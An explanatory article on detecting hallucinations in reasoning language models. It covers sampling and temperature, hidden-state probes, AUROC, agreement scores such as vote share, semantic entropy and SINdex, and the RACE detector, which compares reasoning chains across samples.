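# Detecting hallucinations from several sampled reasoning paths, and matching written reasoning steps with hidden states

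## The basic terms of hallucination detection in reasoning models

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported. Hallucination detection is the task of flagging such outputs automatically, usually by giving each answer a score that rises with the risk that the answer is false. One possible basis for the score is disagreement among the answers, and the reasoning before them, when a model is asked the same question several times. Another is the model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes as it produces each word. Some recent detectors try to match the written reasoning with these activations, which is difficult because a few texts are hard to compare with a very large array of numbers. Papers on the subject call this matching "alignment", which is unrelated to the use of the word for making AI systems follow human aims.

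### How a model generates text, and why two runs differ

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, drawn from a fixed vocabulary that typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries. According to Hydari and Iqbal (2026) in *The Token Not Taken*, the model starts each step by using all the tokens so far to compute a raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. It converts these scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder then picks one entry. The chosen token is added to the input for the next step.

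Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the decoder picks. If $z_v$ is the raw score of token $v$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature $T=1$, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73 percent. This rises to 88 percent at $T=0.5$ and falls to 62 percent at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token takes nearly all of the probability. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) equates this limit with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. At any temperature above zero, the decoder draws at random from the distribution, often after discarding the least likely tokens. Two runs on the same question can therefore pick different tokens, and because every later token depends on the earlier ones,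 a single difference can change the rest of the text.

Greedy decoding should remove the variation, but in practice some remains. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them changes the last digits of the result, and that order depends on things like how many requests the server handles at once. These differences are numerical rather than random, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out, but they can still flip the choice between two nearly tied tokens. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65 to 46.64 percent in another run on the same question. They tested four models under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on a set of competition maths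 problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points at the common 16-bit precision (bfloat16), and the variation disappeared at 32 bits.

Disagreement between a model's sampled answers is an imperfect warning sign of hallucination, because it depends on the temperature and, to a lesser degree, the hardware, as well as on how unsure the model is. A disagreement figure therefore means very little without its sampling settings.

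### Chains of thought, hidden states and probes

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Asked how many cars are in a parking lot that held 3 before 2 more arrived, the model writes "3 + 2 = 5" and then answers 5. Early models did this when the prompt contained worked examples. Reasoning models are trained to do it, and their chains are often very long. A reasoning path is one complete generation for a question, including both the chain and the answer. A written step is one segment of the chain, which researchers extract with a rule or another model. The trace boundary is the last token of the reasoning, just before the answer begins.

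A long reasoning chain can use up the token limit before the model gives an answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in its reasoning mode with a limit of 256 new tokens. The reasoning used all 256, the average answer was zero tokens long, and accuracy was 8.4 percent. A careless evaluator would count those empty answers as hallucinations.

As the model generates text, it passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for each token, called a hidden state. For a text of $m$ tokens, the hidden states at one layer form a matrix $H \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times d}$, with one row per token and $d$ numbers in each row. Hidden states depend on context. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "bank", which enters the first layer as the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit,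 but leaves the last layer as a very different vector in each case. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last token's vector from the final layer by a fixed matrix to get the raw scores in the formula above.

A path of 2,000 tokens through a model with 32 layers yields 64,000 of these vectors, so researchers have to choose which ones to keep. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol, average the vectors over the answer's tokens by default. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, take the vector at the answer's last token. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) keeps the middle layer's vector for every generated token.

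A probe turns such a vector into a verdict. It is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property, in this case whether the answer is wrong. The simplest kind computes

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled answers, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself stays as it was. A successful probe shows that the vectors differ between right and wrong answers in the data at hand. Why they differ is another matter, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a detector on reasoning traces can latch on to stylistic quirks that have no bearing on whether the answer is correct.

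### The detection task and its labels

Zhang and colleagues write the task as a function $G(x, r, a)$ of the prompt $x$, the reasoning $r$ and the answer $a$. A detector computes a real-valued score and applies a threshold to turn it into a yes-or-no verdict. The direction of the score is a convention. For Li and colleagues, a higher score means a higher risk of hallucination, whereas Zhang and colleagues label truthful answers 1, so anyone comparing papers has to check which direction each one uses.

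To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were false. They usually use another language model to compare each answer with a reference. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to mark each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and drop the abstentions. Zhang and colleagues use Qwen3-32B. Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, use two models as judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and have human experts settle disagreements. This is more careful, though both models can still make the same mistake.

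In these set-ups, the label usually applies only to the final answer, not to the reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) show a reasoning path about whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. The path compares two population figures and correctly concludes that it isn't, but the researchers concede that the figures are not exactly right. An answer-level label would still count this path as free of hallucination.

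Extracting the final answer from the text is another source of error. Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B outputs on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, with three different rules for finding the final number. Measured accuracy ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent. A judge model handles odd formatting better than a fixed rule does, but it can still mislabel answers, and label errors limit how well a detector can score.

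### AUROC

The usual metric for detectors is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one.

Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the risk scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three right answers the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and a pair is correctly ordered if the wrong answer has the higher score. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right answers, which makes three correctly ordered pairs. The wrong answers at 0.6 and 0.3 each score higher than the right answers at 0.2 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.7, which adds four more. Seven of the nine pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 0.78, or 78 on the percentage scale that most papers use. A tie counts as half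 a correctly ordered pair. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50.

AUROC can also fall below 50, which means that the ranking is reversed. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, asking Qwen3-8B to state its own certainty gave an AUROC of 23.87 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Taken at face value, this means that in roughly three out of four pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the model's stated certainty was higher for the wrong one. The test portion held only about 125 problems, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

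AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores in the example by ten leaves it at 0.78. A user therefore can't learn from it where to set the alarm threshold, or whether a risk score of 0.3 means a 30 percent chance of error.

The pairs normally combine answers to different questions, which can also make the result misleading. If the three wrong answers came from hard questions and the three right ones from easy questions, a detector could do well just by recognising which questions are hard. A within-question comparison prevents this by pairing correct and incorrect paths for the same question only, so difficulty is the same within each pair.

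### What a detector has access to

Researchers sort detectors by how much access to the model they need. Black-box detectors use only text. Gray-box detectors also use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Perplexity, for instance, measures how improbable those tokens were on average. White-box detectors use hidden states or other internal signals. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) notes that commercial interfaces commonly expose token probabilities but not internal states. White-box methods therefore mostly require running the model on one's own machines.

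More access sounds as if it should mean better detection. The family averages that Li and colleagues report over their 17 datasets are surprisingly flat:

| Access | What the detector uses | Average AUROC, Llama-3.2-3B | Average AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text | 66.07 | 60.56 |
| Gray-box | Token probabilities | 66.47 | 64.61 |
| White-box | Hidden states, attention | 65.91 | 64.97 |

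The average score for a family of detectors hides the differences between its strong and weak methods. On Llama-3.2-3B, the white-box detector MIND, which uses the hidden states that arise during generation, scored 75.45, while CCS, another white-box method, scored 56.67. Hidden states make higher scores possible, but a poor method can fail to make good use of them.

Some detectors at every level of access sample several generations. SelfCheckGPT compares the texts of several samples. One version does this with an NLI model, a classifier that judges whether one text entails or contradicts another. The benchmark's version of semantic entropy also uses token probabilities, and EigenScore measures how far the hidden states of several samples spread out. Perplexity and ordinary probes need only one generation, so they take much less compute.

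### From voting to detection

The practice of sampling several chains of thought goes back to Wang and colleagues, who wanted better answers and had no detector in mind. Their method, self-consistency, samples $m$ reasoning paths for one question, reads off the final answer $a_i$ of each, and returns the most frequent one:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. One of their examples is a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end; the question is how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60, forgot the last stretch and answered 40. One sampled path subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both arrived at 25, which is correct. With 40 paths per question, Google's PaLM-540B went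 from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K.

The paper also tested weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the path, adjusted for length. This yielded 74.1 percent, no better than plain counting, because the model gave all its solutions, good and bad, about the same adjusted probability. At least for these 2022 models, the votes carried information missing from the probability of a single path.

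Detection uses the same votes to estimate the risk that the winning answer is wrong. Suppose 38 of 40 paths give the winning answer to one question and 15 of 40 give the winning answer to another. Voting returns the winning answer in both cases, regardless of its share of the votes. A detector uses that share. Subtracting it from one gives a risk score of 0.05 for the first answer and about 0.63 for the second. The winner's share is the simplest agreement score, a number that measures how consistent several generations for one question are. Wang and colleagues found that this share correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and they proposed low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

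This approach assumes that many routes lead to the correct answer, while faulty reasoning tends to lead to different answers, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. This is often true, but a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer 40 times. The vote share then indicates almost no risk, despite what is called a self-consistent error. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detectors across benchmarks, therefore calls consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support". Counting votes also requires answers that can be matched exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Semantic entropy is one way to avoid this requirement, because it groups free-text answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

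Voting also ignores the reasoning behind each answer. The two routes to 25 miles count the same as one route taken twice, although independent routes to the same number seem like better evidence. Examining a single path is of limited help because, as Song and colleagues observe, one path often looks logically consistent even when its conclusion is false. This raises the questions of what several reasoning paths reveal about an answer that one path does not, and how to compare that information with hidden states, since the paths consist of sentences and the hidden states consist of one vector per token per layer.

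## How agreement among sampled answers becomes a graded score

The vote share works only when answers match exactly, and it doesn't reflect how the losing votes divide. Several later scores remove one or both of these limits. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the example question "What is the capital of Canada?" To compare the scores, suppose a model answers this question ten times, and six answers mean Ottawa, three mean Toronto and one means Montreal.

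### Vote share and SelfCheckGPT

In the example, the vote share is 6/10, or 0.6, and the risk score is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Both would be the same whether the other four samples all meant Toronto or named four different cities. Matching answers is easy when the format is rigid. For one dataset in *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tell the model to put one or two words between fixed tags, and they compare only those words. Matching is harder in free text, where "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" are the same answer but different strings.

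SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, skips the counting. It takes one main answer $a_0$ and measures how badly each of $N$ further samples fits it. *BEACON* (2026) lists three ways of doing so: a similarity score computed from word vectors, the overlap in single words, and the probability of contradiction according to an NLI model. The NLI version averages that probability over the samples:

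$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid a_0, a_i)$$

For a long answer, SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence separately. Suppose the main answer is Ottawa, and the NLI model gives a contradiction probability of 0.05 to each of the six agreeing samples and 0.9 to each of the other four. The score is the average, 0.39, which is close to one minus the vote share. If the main answer were Toronto, seven samples would contradict it and the score would be 0.645. The score therefore applies to the particular answer that the user sees. SelfCheckGPT also doesn't need a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers are the same, so a hedged sample such as "Ottawa or Toronto" can get an intermediate probability.

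### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in *Nature* in 2024. The method clusters the sampled answers by meaning. An NLI model compares each new answer with a representative of every existing cluster. The answer joins a cluster if the two texts entail each other, and starts a new one if it fits none. This two-way test is strict, so it may put two correct answers in separate clusters. For example, "Ottawa, which lies in Ontario" entails "Ottawa", but "Ottawa" doesn't entail that the city lies in Ontario. Wordy answers can therefore raise the entropy even when the samples don't disagree.

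*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead groups answers by their embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that a separate model computes for a whole text. Two answers share a cluster if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.75, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. For multiple-choice questions, *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) groups answers by the chosen letter.

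If cluster $c$ holds $n_c$ of the $N$ samples, its share is $p_c = n_c/N$ and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

The three clusters in the example contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, for a total entropy of 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Entropy is 0 when all ten answers mean the same and 2.30 when all ten differ. With six votes for Ottawa and four for Toronto, it would be 0.67. If those four votes went to four different cities instead, it would be 1.23, so entropy reflects the spread of the other answers, which the vote share does not. But entropy doesn't show whether the leading answer has a majority. Clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 have exactly the same entropy as clusters of 4, 3 and 3, about 1.09, although only the first set has a majority answer.

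### Sampling error and coarseness

Ten samples are a small poll. If the model gives its leading answer with probability $p$ on any one run, the share of that answer among $N$ runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is about 0.15 for ten samples and 0.22 for five. A 95 percent interval around the 0.6 in the example runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. Errors of this size can rank questions in the wrong order. If the model gives its main answer with probability 0.6 on one question and 0.8 on another, then with five samples each, the counts come out in the wrong order 14 percent of the time and tie another 21 percent of the time.

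Ties are common because so few scores are possible. Five samples can fall into clusters in only seven ways:

| Cluster sizes | Vote share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |

A detector that computes entropy from these counts sorts thousands of questions into seven bins and can't rank the questions within a bin. The top row matters most because a question the model answers correctly five times and one it gets wrong in the same way five times both score 0. Ten samples allow 42 groupings and 39 different entropies, which makes the ranking finer, but unanimous answers still all score 0.

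Even an exact vote share would measure how often the model repeats an answer rather than how often it is right, so a share of 0.6 doesn't imply a 60 percent chance of being right. Welch and colleagues sorted answers into ten bins by vote share and measured the average gap between share and accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that also takes images, the gap was 8 percentage points on MathVista, a set of maths problems with pictures, and 28 points on a set of expert-level exam questions.

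### Finer scores from similarity

One way to break ties is to look at how similar the answers within a cluster are. SINdex, which Abdaljalil and colleagues proposed in 2025, shrinks the share of each cluster according to the average cosine similarity $\bar s_c$ between its members' embeddings. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, use it as one part of a larger detector called RACE. With the sum over pairs of answers written as an average, the score is

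$$p'_c = p_c \, \bar s_c, \qquad \text{SINdex} = -\sum_c p'_c \ln p'_c$$

Suppose the average similarity is 0.95 among the six Ottawa answers and 0.90 among the three Toronto answers. The lone Montreal answer has no other answer to be compared with, so the formula leaves its similarity undefined, and 1 is the natural choice. Multiplying the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by these similarities gives 0.57, 0.27 and 0.10. The score is then 0.904, compared with a plain entropy of 0.898.

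The adjustment barely changes the score in this example, but it does distinguish between unanimous sets of answers. Ten answers in one cluster score 0.02 if their average similarity is 0.98 and 0.08 if it is 0.92, whereas plain entropy gives both 0. However, the adjusted shares no longer add up to 1, and the function $-p \ln p$ peaks when $p$ is about 0.37. Below that point, looser agreement within a cluster lowers the score, although it ought to mean more risk. In the example, the Toronto cluster's contribution falls from 0.361 to 0.354.

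Some methods don't use clusters. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024) average the similarity over all pairs of answers. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, splits each response into claims and, for every pair of responses, divides the number of claims they share by the number that appear in either. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) lists several more methods that use graded similarities instead of hard groups.

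These scores take very little time to compute once the samples exist. In a timing test by Wang, Su and colleagues, SINdex took 0.02 seconds. However, similarity scores can miss contradictions, because two sentences that differ only in giving 1912 or 1913 as the date can have nearly identical embeddings.

### Finer scores from token probabilities

Token probabilities can also separate ties, if the model's interface exposes them. The version of semantic entropy used by Li and colleagues starts from the log-probability $\ell_i$ of each complete sampled answer. It turns these into weights that add up to 1 and sums the weights in each cluster:

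$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad p_c = \sum_{i \in c} w_i$$

The entropy formula stays the same. If any probabilities are missing, every sample gets an equal weight, which is equivalent to counting samples. Suppose each Ottawa answer is twice as probable as each of the other four. Ottawa's share rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.70. An answer to which the model gives a higher probability benefits twice, because it tends to appear in more samples and each copy gets more weight. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer can get almost no weight compared with a short one.

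Reasoning can also make an answer's probability a worse signal of which answers to discard, a problem Welch and colleagues studied in models that take both images and text. They rated each signal on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 is no better than discarding at random. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, asking for a chain of thought lowered the rating for the answer's probability from 0.43 to 0.22 but raised the rating for the vote share over ten samples from 0.35 to 0.68. With the reasoning-trained version of the model, the ratings were 0.01 for probability and 0.77 for vote share.

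Their explanation is that the reasoning usually settles on an answer before the final answer begins. The answer's tokens are then easy to predict from the preceding text, whether or not the answer is right. To test this, they took 3,900 cases from another dataset, blanked out every mention of the answer in the chain of thought and recomputed the answer's probability. The ranking value rose from 0.14 to 0.48, while blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that mentions of the answer are much of the reason the ranking value is low. Reasoning can also make the vote share less useful for ranking answers. On a task of naming pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the vote share's ranking value fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

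Welch and colleagues didn't test semantic entropy, but a version that weights samples by these same probabilities could have the same problem. If every answer is nearly certain given its own reasoning, the weights are nearly equal and add little information beyond the counts. Any remaining differences may reflect length and phrasing.

### More samples, and when to stop

Halving the error of the vote share takes four times as many samples. Entropy computed from counts is too low on average because it misses rare meanings, and more samples reduce this bias. For example, a meaning that the model produces 5 percent of the time is absent from ten samples in 60 percent of cases, and is then assigned zero probability. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found this underestimation at typical sample sizes when it compared estimates from 5 to 100 samples with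 a reference that used token probabilities and 100 samples.

Statisticians have partial remedies. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* applies the Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(K-1)/(2N)$ to the entropy, where $K$ is the number of clusters seen and $N$ is the number of samples. For the ten answers about Canada, this adds 0.1 and brings the entropy to about 1.00. The correction adds nothing when all the samples agree, so those questions, the largest group of ties, remain tied. *SENECA* (2026) estimates the total probability of meanings absent from the samples, and reports smaller errors than existing estimators on small samples from 72 test distributions. A more accurate entropy estimate may not improve AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

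Generating several answers in parallel increases total computation much more than it increases running time. Wang, Su and colleagues timed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, on 100 questions with a single graphics processor. One answer took 30.91 seconds on average, and one answer plus five samples generated in parallel took 43.28 seconds, only 40 percent longer. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* puts the computational overhead of semantic entropy at five to ten times.

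Extra samples also help less if they are all alike. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are unsure, which leaves the entropy near zero. More aggressive sampling settings increase variety but make the output less stable.

Adaptive stopping saves samples on easy questions. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, describe a rule by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) that looks only at the counts $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the two leading answers. It treats the question as a contest between these two and computes the probability that the leader would stay ahead if sampling went on:

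$$P = 1 - I_{1/2}(v_1 + 1,\; v_2 + 1)$$

Here $I_{1/2}$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which gives the probability that the leader's true share of the two-way vote is below one half. Sampling stops once $P$ reaches 0.95. Four identical answers in a row are enough, with $P = 0.97$. Ottawa's lead of 6 to 3 gives only 0.83, so sampling would continue. If Toronto stayed at 3, Ottawa would need 9 votes.

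Kim and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed 16 samples on five models of 3 to 27 billion parameters. On GSM8K, it cut computation by 49 to 71 percent and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. On Omni-Math, a much harder set of olympiad problems, it cut computation by only 7 to 34 percent. Their own method, ReASC, reduces computation further. It accepts a single response if the model's token probabilities seem confident enough, and otherwise gives more weight to confident responses when counting answers. On GSM8K, it cut computation by 64 to 82 percent when the researchers had labelled examples for setting its threshold.

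These experiments measured the accuracy of the voted answer, and a stopping rule that works well for voting can make detection worse. A rule that stops after four matching answers gives every question that triggers it the same perfect agreement, although a fifth or tenth sample, skipped to save computation, might have given a different answer. When ReASC accepts a single response, there is no agreement to measure. A repeated mistake also triggers the stop as quickly as a repeated correct answer. A detector could still use the rule to decide which questions merit extra samples, but it would need a minimum number of samples for every question.

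### Results on reasoning models

Wang, Su and colleagues ran several of these scores as baselines on seven reasoning models and four question-answering datasets, applying them only to the final answers. Semantic entropy did badly, with an AUROC of 45 to 54 (chance level) on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and 60 to 66 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. SINdex scored 65 to 73 on NQ-Open and 77 to 89 on TriviaQA. Averaging the similarity over all pairs of answers, without clustering them, came close to SINdex and beat it in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Most of SINdex's advantage over semantic entropy therefore can't come from its particular formula.

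The reason semantic entropy fell so far behind is less clear. The version in this comparison needs token probabilities, and a plain score computed from token probabilities was also near chance on many of the reasoning models, which fits the account by Welch and colleagues. However, semantic entropy reached 84 on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary model, when the prompt asked the model to think step by step, so writing out some reasoning doesn't ruin the score by itself. Grouping may be part of the problem, since Wang, Su and colleagues adjusted SINdex's similarity setting for clustering to 0.9 to suit long outputs but describe no such adjustment for semantic entropy.

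Zhang and colleagues ran two of the same baselines and got much lower numbers. Both papers cover DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on TriviaQA:

| | Wang, Su and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (AUROC) | 59.66 | 49.97 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version (AUROC) | 76.76 | 50.33 |
| Average embedding similarity (AUROC) | 76.73 | not tested |
| SINdex (AUROC) | 77.55 | not tested |
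| Word overlap between samples (AUROC) | not tested | 50.27 |
| Samples per question | 5 | 10 |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Judge model for the labels | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B |

SelfCheckGPT goes from useful to worthless between the two columns. This is unlikely to be chance, because Zhang and colleagues tested on roughly 2,500 questions, which keeps the random error of an AUROC to about one point. Their larger number of samples should have helped, but the lower temperature hurts because it makes samples more alike and produces more ties. The labels also differ. Zhang and colleagues count an answer that doesn't attempt the question as a hallucination, so a model that gives the same vague reply ten times gets a high agreement score but is still marked wrong. Wang, Su and colleagues limit the main output to 2,048 tokens and drop cases where the model hasn't finished reasoning by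 then, which probably removes some of the hardest questions. The two teams also used different NLI models for SelfCheckGPT.

Results also vary widely within the second study. With Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy scored 72.51 on GSM8K, where answers are single numbers and easy to group, and 58.37 on TriviaQA. With the DeepSeek model, it scored 61.98 on GSM8K and 43.60 on MATH-500, though the MATH-500 test portion was small. Neither paper does the one-at-a-time tests of its settings needed to explain the gap on TriviaQA. Until someone does, these figures can be used to compare scores within one paper, but they are of little use for predicting how well an agreement score will work on a new reasoning model.

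## Comparing the written reasoning of several samples

Agreement scores computed from final answers ignore how each path reached its answer. Wang, Su and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require several facts: "Robert Smith founded the multinational company headquartered in what city?" DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, answered New York City three times and Washington, D.C. once, so New York City had a vote share of 0.75. But the three New York paths relied on three different companies. One moved from Procter & Gamble to "Smith & Nance". Another placed Robert Smith at a firm that is now part of Ogilvy. The third replaced him with a William A. Smith, described as the founder of Smith Barney, and concluded that the city was definitely New York. The researchers label the answer a hallucination.

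Voting relies on faulty reasoning scattering across many wrong answers, which didn't happen here. New York is an easy guess for the headquarters of a large company, so several mistaken paths can lead to it. A useful comparison of reasoning has to distinguish contradictions from harmless differences. In the bike-trip example, two paths reached the right answer by different but compatible calculations, whereas the company in the HotpotQA question can't be both Smith & Nance and Smith Barney.

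### How RACE shortens each chain

RACE, short for Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation, is the detector that Wang, Su and colleagues built for this purpose. It takes one main output, produced by greedy decoding, and five more sampled at a temperature of 1.0, and it scores the risk that the main answer is false. Before comparing anything, it shortens every chain to the steps that lead to its answer. An extractor $f$ does this from the question $Q$, the answer $A$ and the full reasoning $R$:

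$$C = f(Q, A, R)$$

The extractor is a fine-tuned version of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To make its training data, the researchers had a small reasoning model work through questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, another dataset of questions that need several facts. The larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then summarised each reasoning chain in several ways, with a marker for each step. The researchers chose the shortest summary that led the larger model to the correct answer, and discarded it if an NLI model gave it an entailment score below 0.9 against the original chain.

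Shortening removes false starts such as the Procter & Gamble guess. A raw chain that tries out two companies conflicts with itself, and some part of it will conflict with almost any other chain. But the extractor receives the answer and has learned to write a short route to it, so it could make a confused chain look more orderly than it was. The NLI filter checked the training summaries, but RACE has no such check on the summaries the extractor writes afterwards.

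### The contradiction score

RACE compares each step $c_j$ of the shortened main chain with each of the $N$ shortened sampled chains $C_i$. An NLI model gives the probability $\delta$ that the two contradict each other, and RACE averages it over the samples and takes a weighted sum over the steps:

$$S_{CC} = \sum_j w_j \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta(c_j, C_i) \right)$$

RACE compares one step with a whole chain, so the chains can differ in the number and order of their steps. It uses only the main chain as the reference, so with six chains it compares five pairs instead of all fifteen.

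The weights $w_j$ come from attention, the numbers a model computes to set how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. The extractor reads the question, the shortened chain and the answer. RACE then measures how much attention the answer's tokens give to each step and scales the results to add up to 1. It uses the extractor's attention because commercial interfaces usually don't expose the attention of the model under test.

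Suppose the main chain has three steps with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second step names the company, and the five samples contradict it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, for an average of 0.7. The averages for the first and third steps are 0.1 and 0.2. The score is then

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.30$$

With equal weights it would be 0.33. The attention weights seem to matter little in practice. On HotpotQA, they raised the AUROC of the complete detector by 0.2 to 0.6 points over equal weights, depending on the model.

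The NLI model matters more, and it can either miss a conflict or report one that isn't there. In the formula, it receives a step and a chain but not the question. It might well find no contradiction between "William A. Smith founded Smith Barney" and "Robert Smith founded Smith & Nance", since they could both be true, even though they are competing answers to the same question.

This kind of comparison can also find contradictions where there are none. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to train models. The model classifies whether each of its steps follows from or contradicts its other sampled paths, and consistent steps receive a larger reward. In a sample of these verdicts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched 97 percent of the entailment verdicts but only 76 percent of the contradiction verdicts. For the base version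 of the model, the figures were 95 and 71 percent. RACE uses a dedicated NLI classifier, so its error rate could be quite different, but it depends entirely on contradiction verdicts, which were less reliable in this test.

Hu and colleagues also give a reason to expect that other samples will expose a bad step. They ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 2,500 problems and used a much larger model to find the faulty step behind each wrong answer. If the fault was a false fact, the larger model wrote a separate question about that fact. In about two thirds of all the wrong answers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had stated a false fact in its reasoning but answered the separate question correctly. A model that gets a fact right when asked about it separately has a fair chance of getting it right in another sample, unless something in the original question leads every path to the same mistake.

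### The other parts of RACE

RACE adds three more numbers to the contradiction score. The first, $S_{AA}$, is the spread of the sampled answers according to SINdex. The second measures how well the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers:

$$S_{CA} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar H(A_i \mid Q, C_{\text{main}})$$

The extractor takes the question and the shortened main chain as input, then computes a probability distribution over the next token at every position in each sampled answer $A_i$. The average entropy of these distributions is $\bar H$, which should be low if the main chain supports the sampled answers.

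As written, this formula can miss a disagreement between the main chain and a sampled answer. Suppose the main chain ends in New York and a sampled answer says Washington. Just before the city's name, the extractor puts nearly all its probability on "New", so the entropy at that position is close to zero even though the sampled answer continues with "Washington". The negative log-probability of "Washington" would detect the mismatch directly, whereas entropy detects it only if that word makes the extractor less certain about the tokens after it.

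The last number, $S_{Coh}$, is the share of named entities, such as people, companies and places, in the main chain's full text that are missing from its shortened version. If the full text names Robert Smith, Procter & Gamble, Smith & Nance and New York City, and the extractor drops only Procter & Gamble, the share is 0.25. The idea is that a model is probably guessing if it mentions many things it doesn't use. RACE uses this number only for reasoning models.

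The final score is the plain sum:

$$S_{RACE} = S_{AA} + S_{CA} + S_{CC} + S_{Coh}$$

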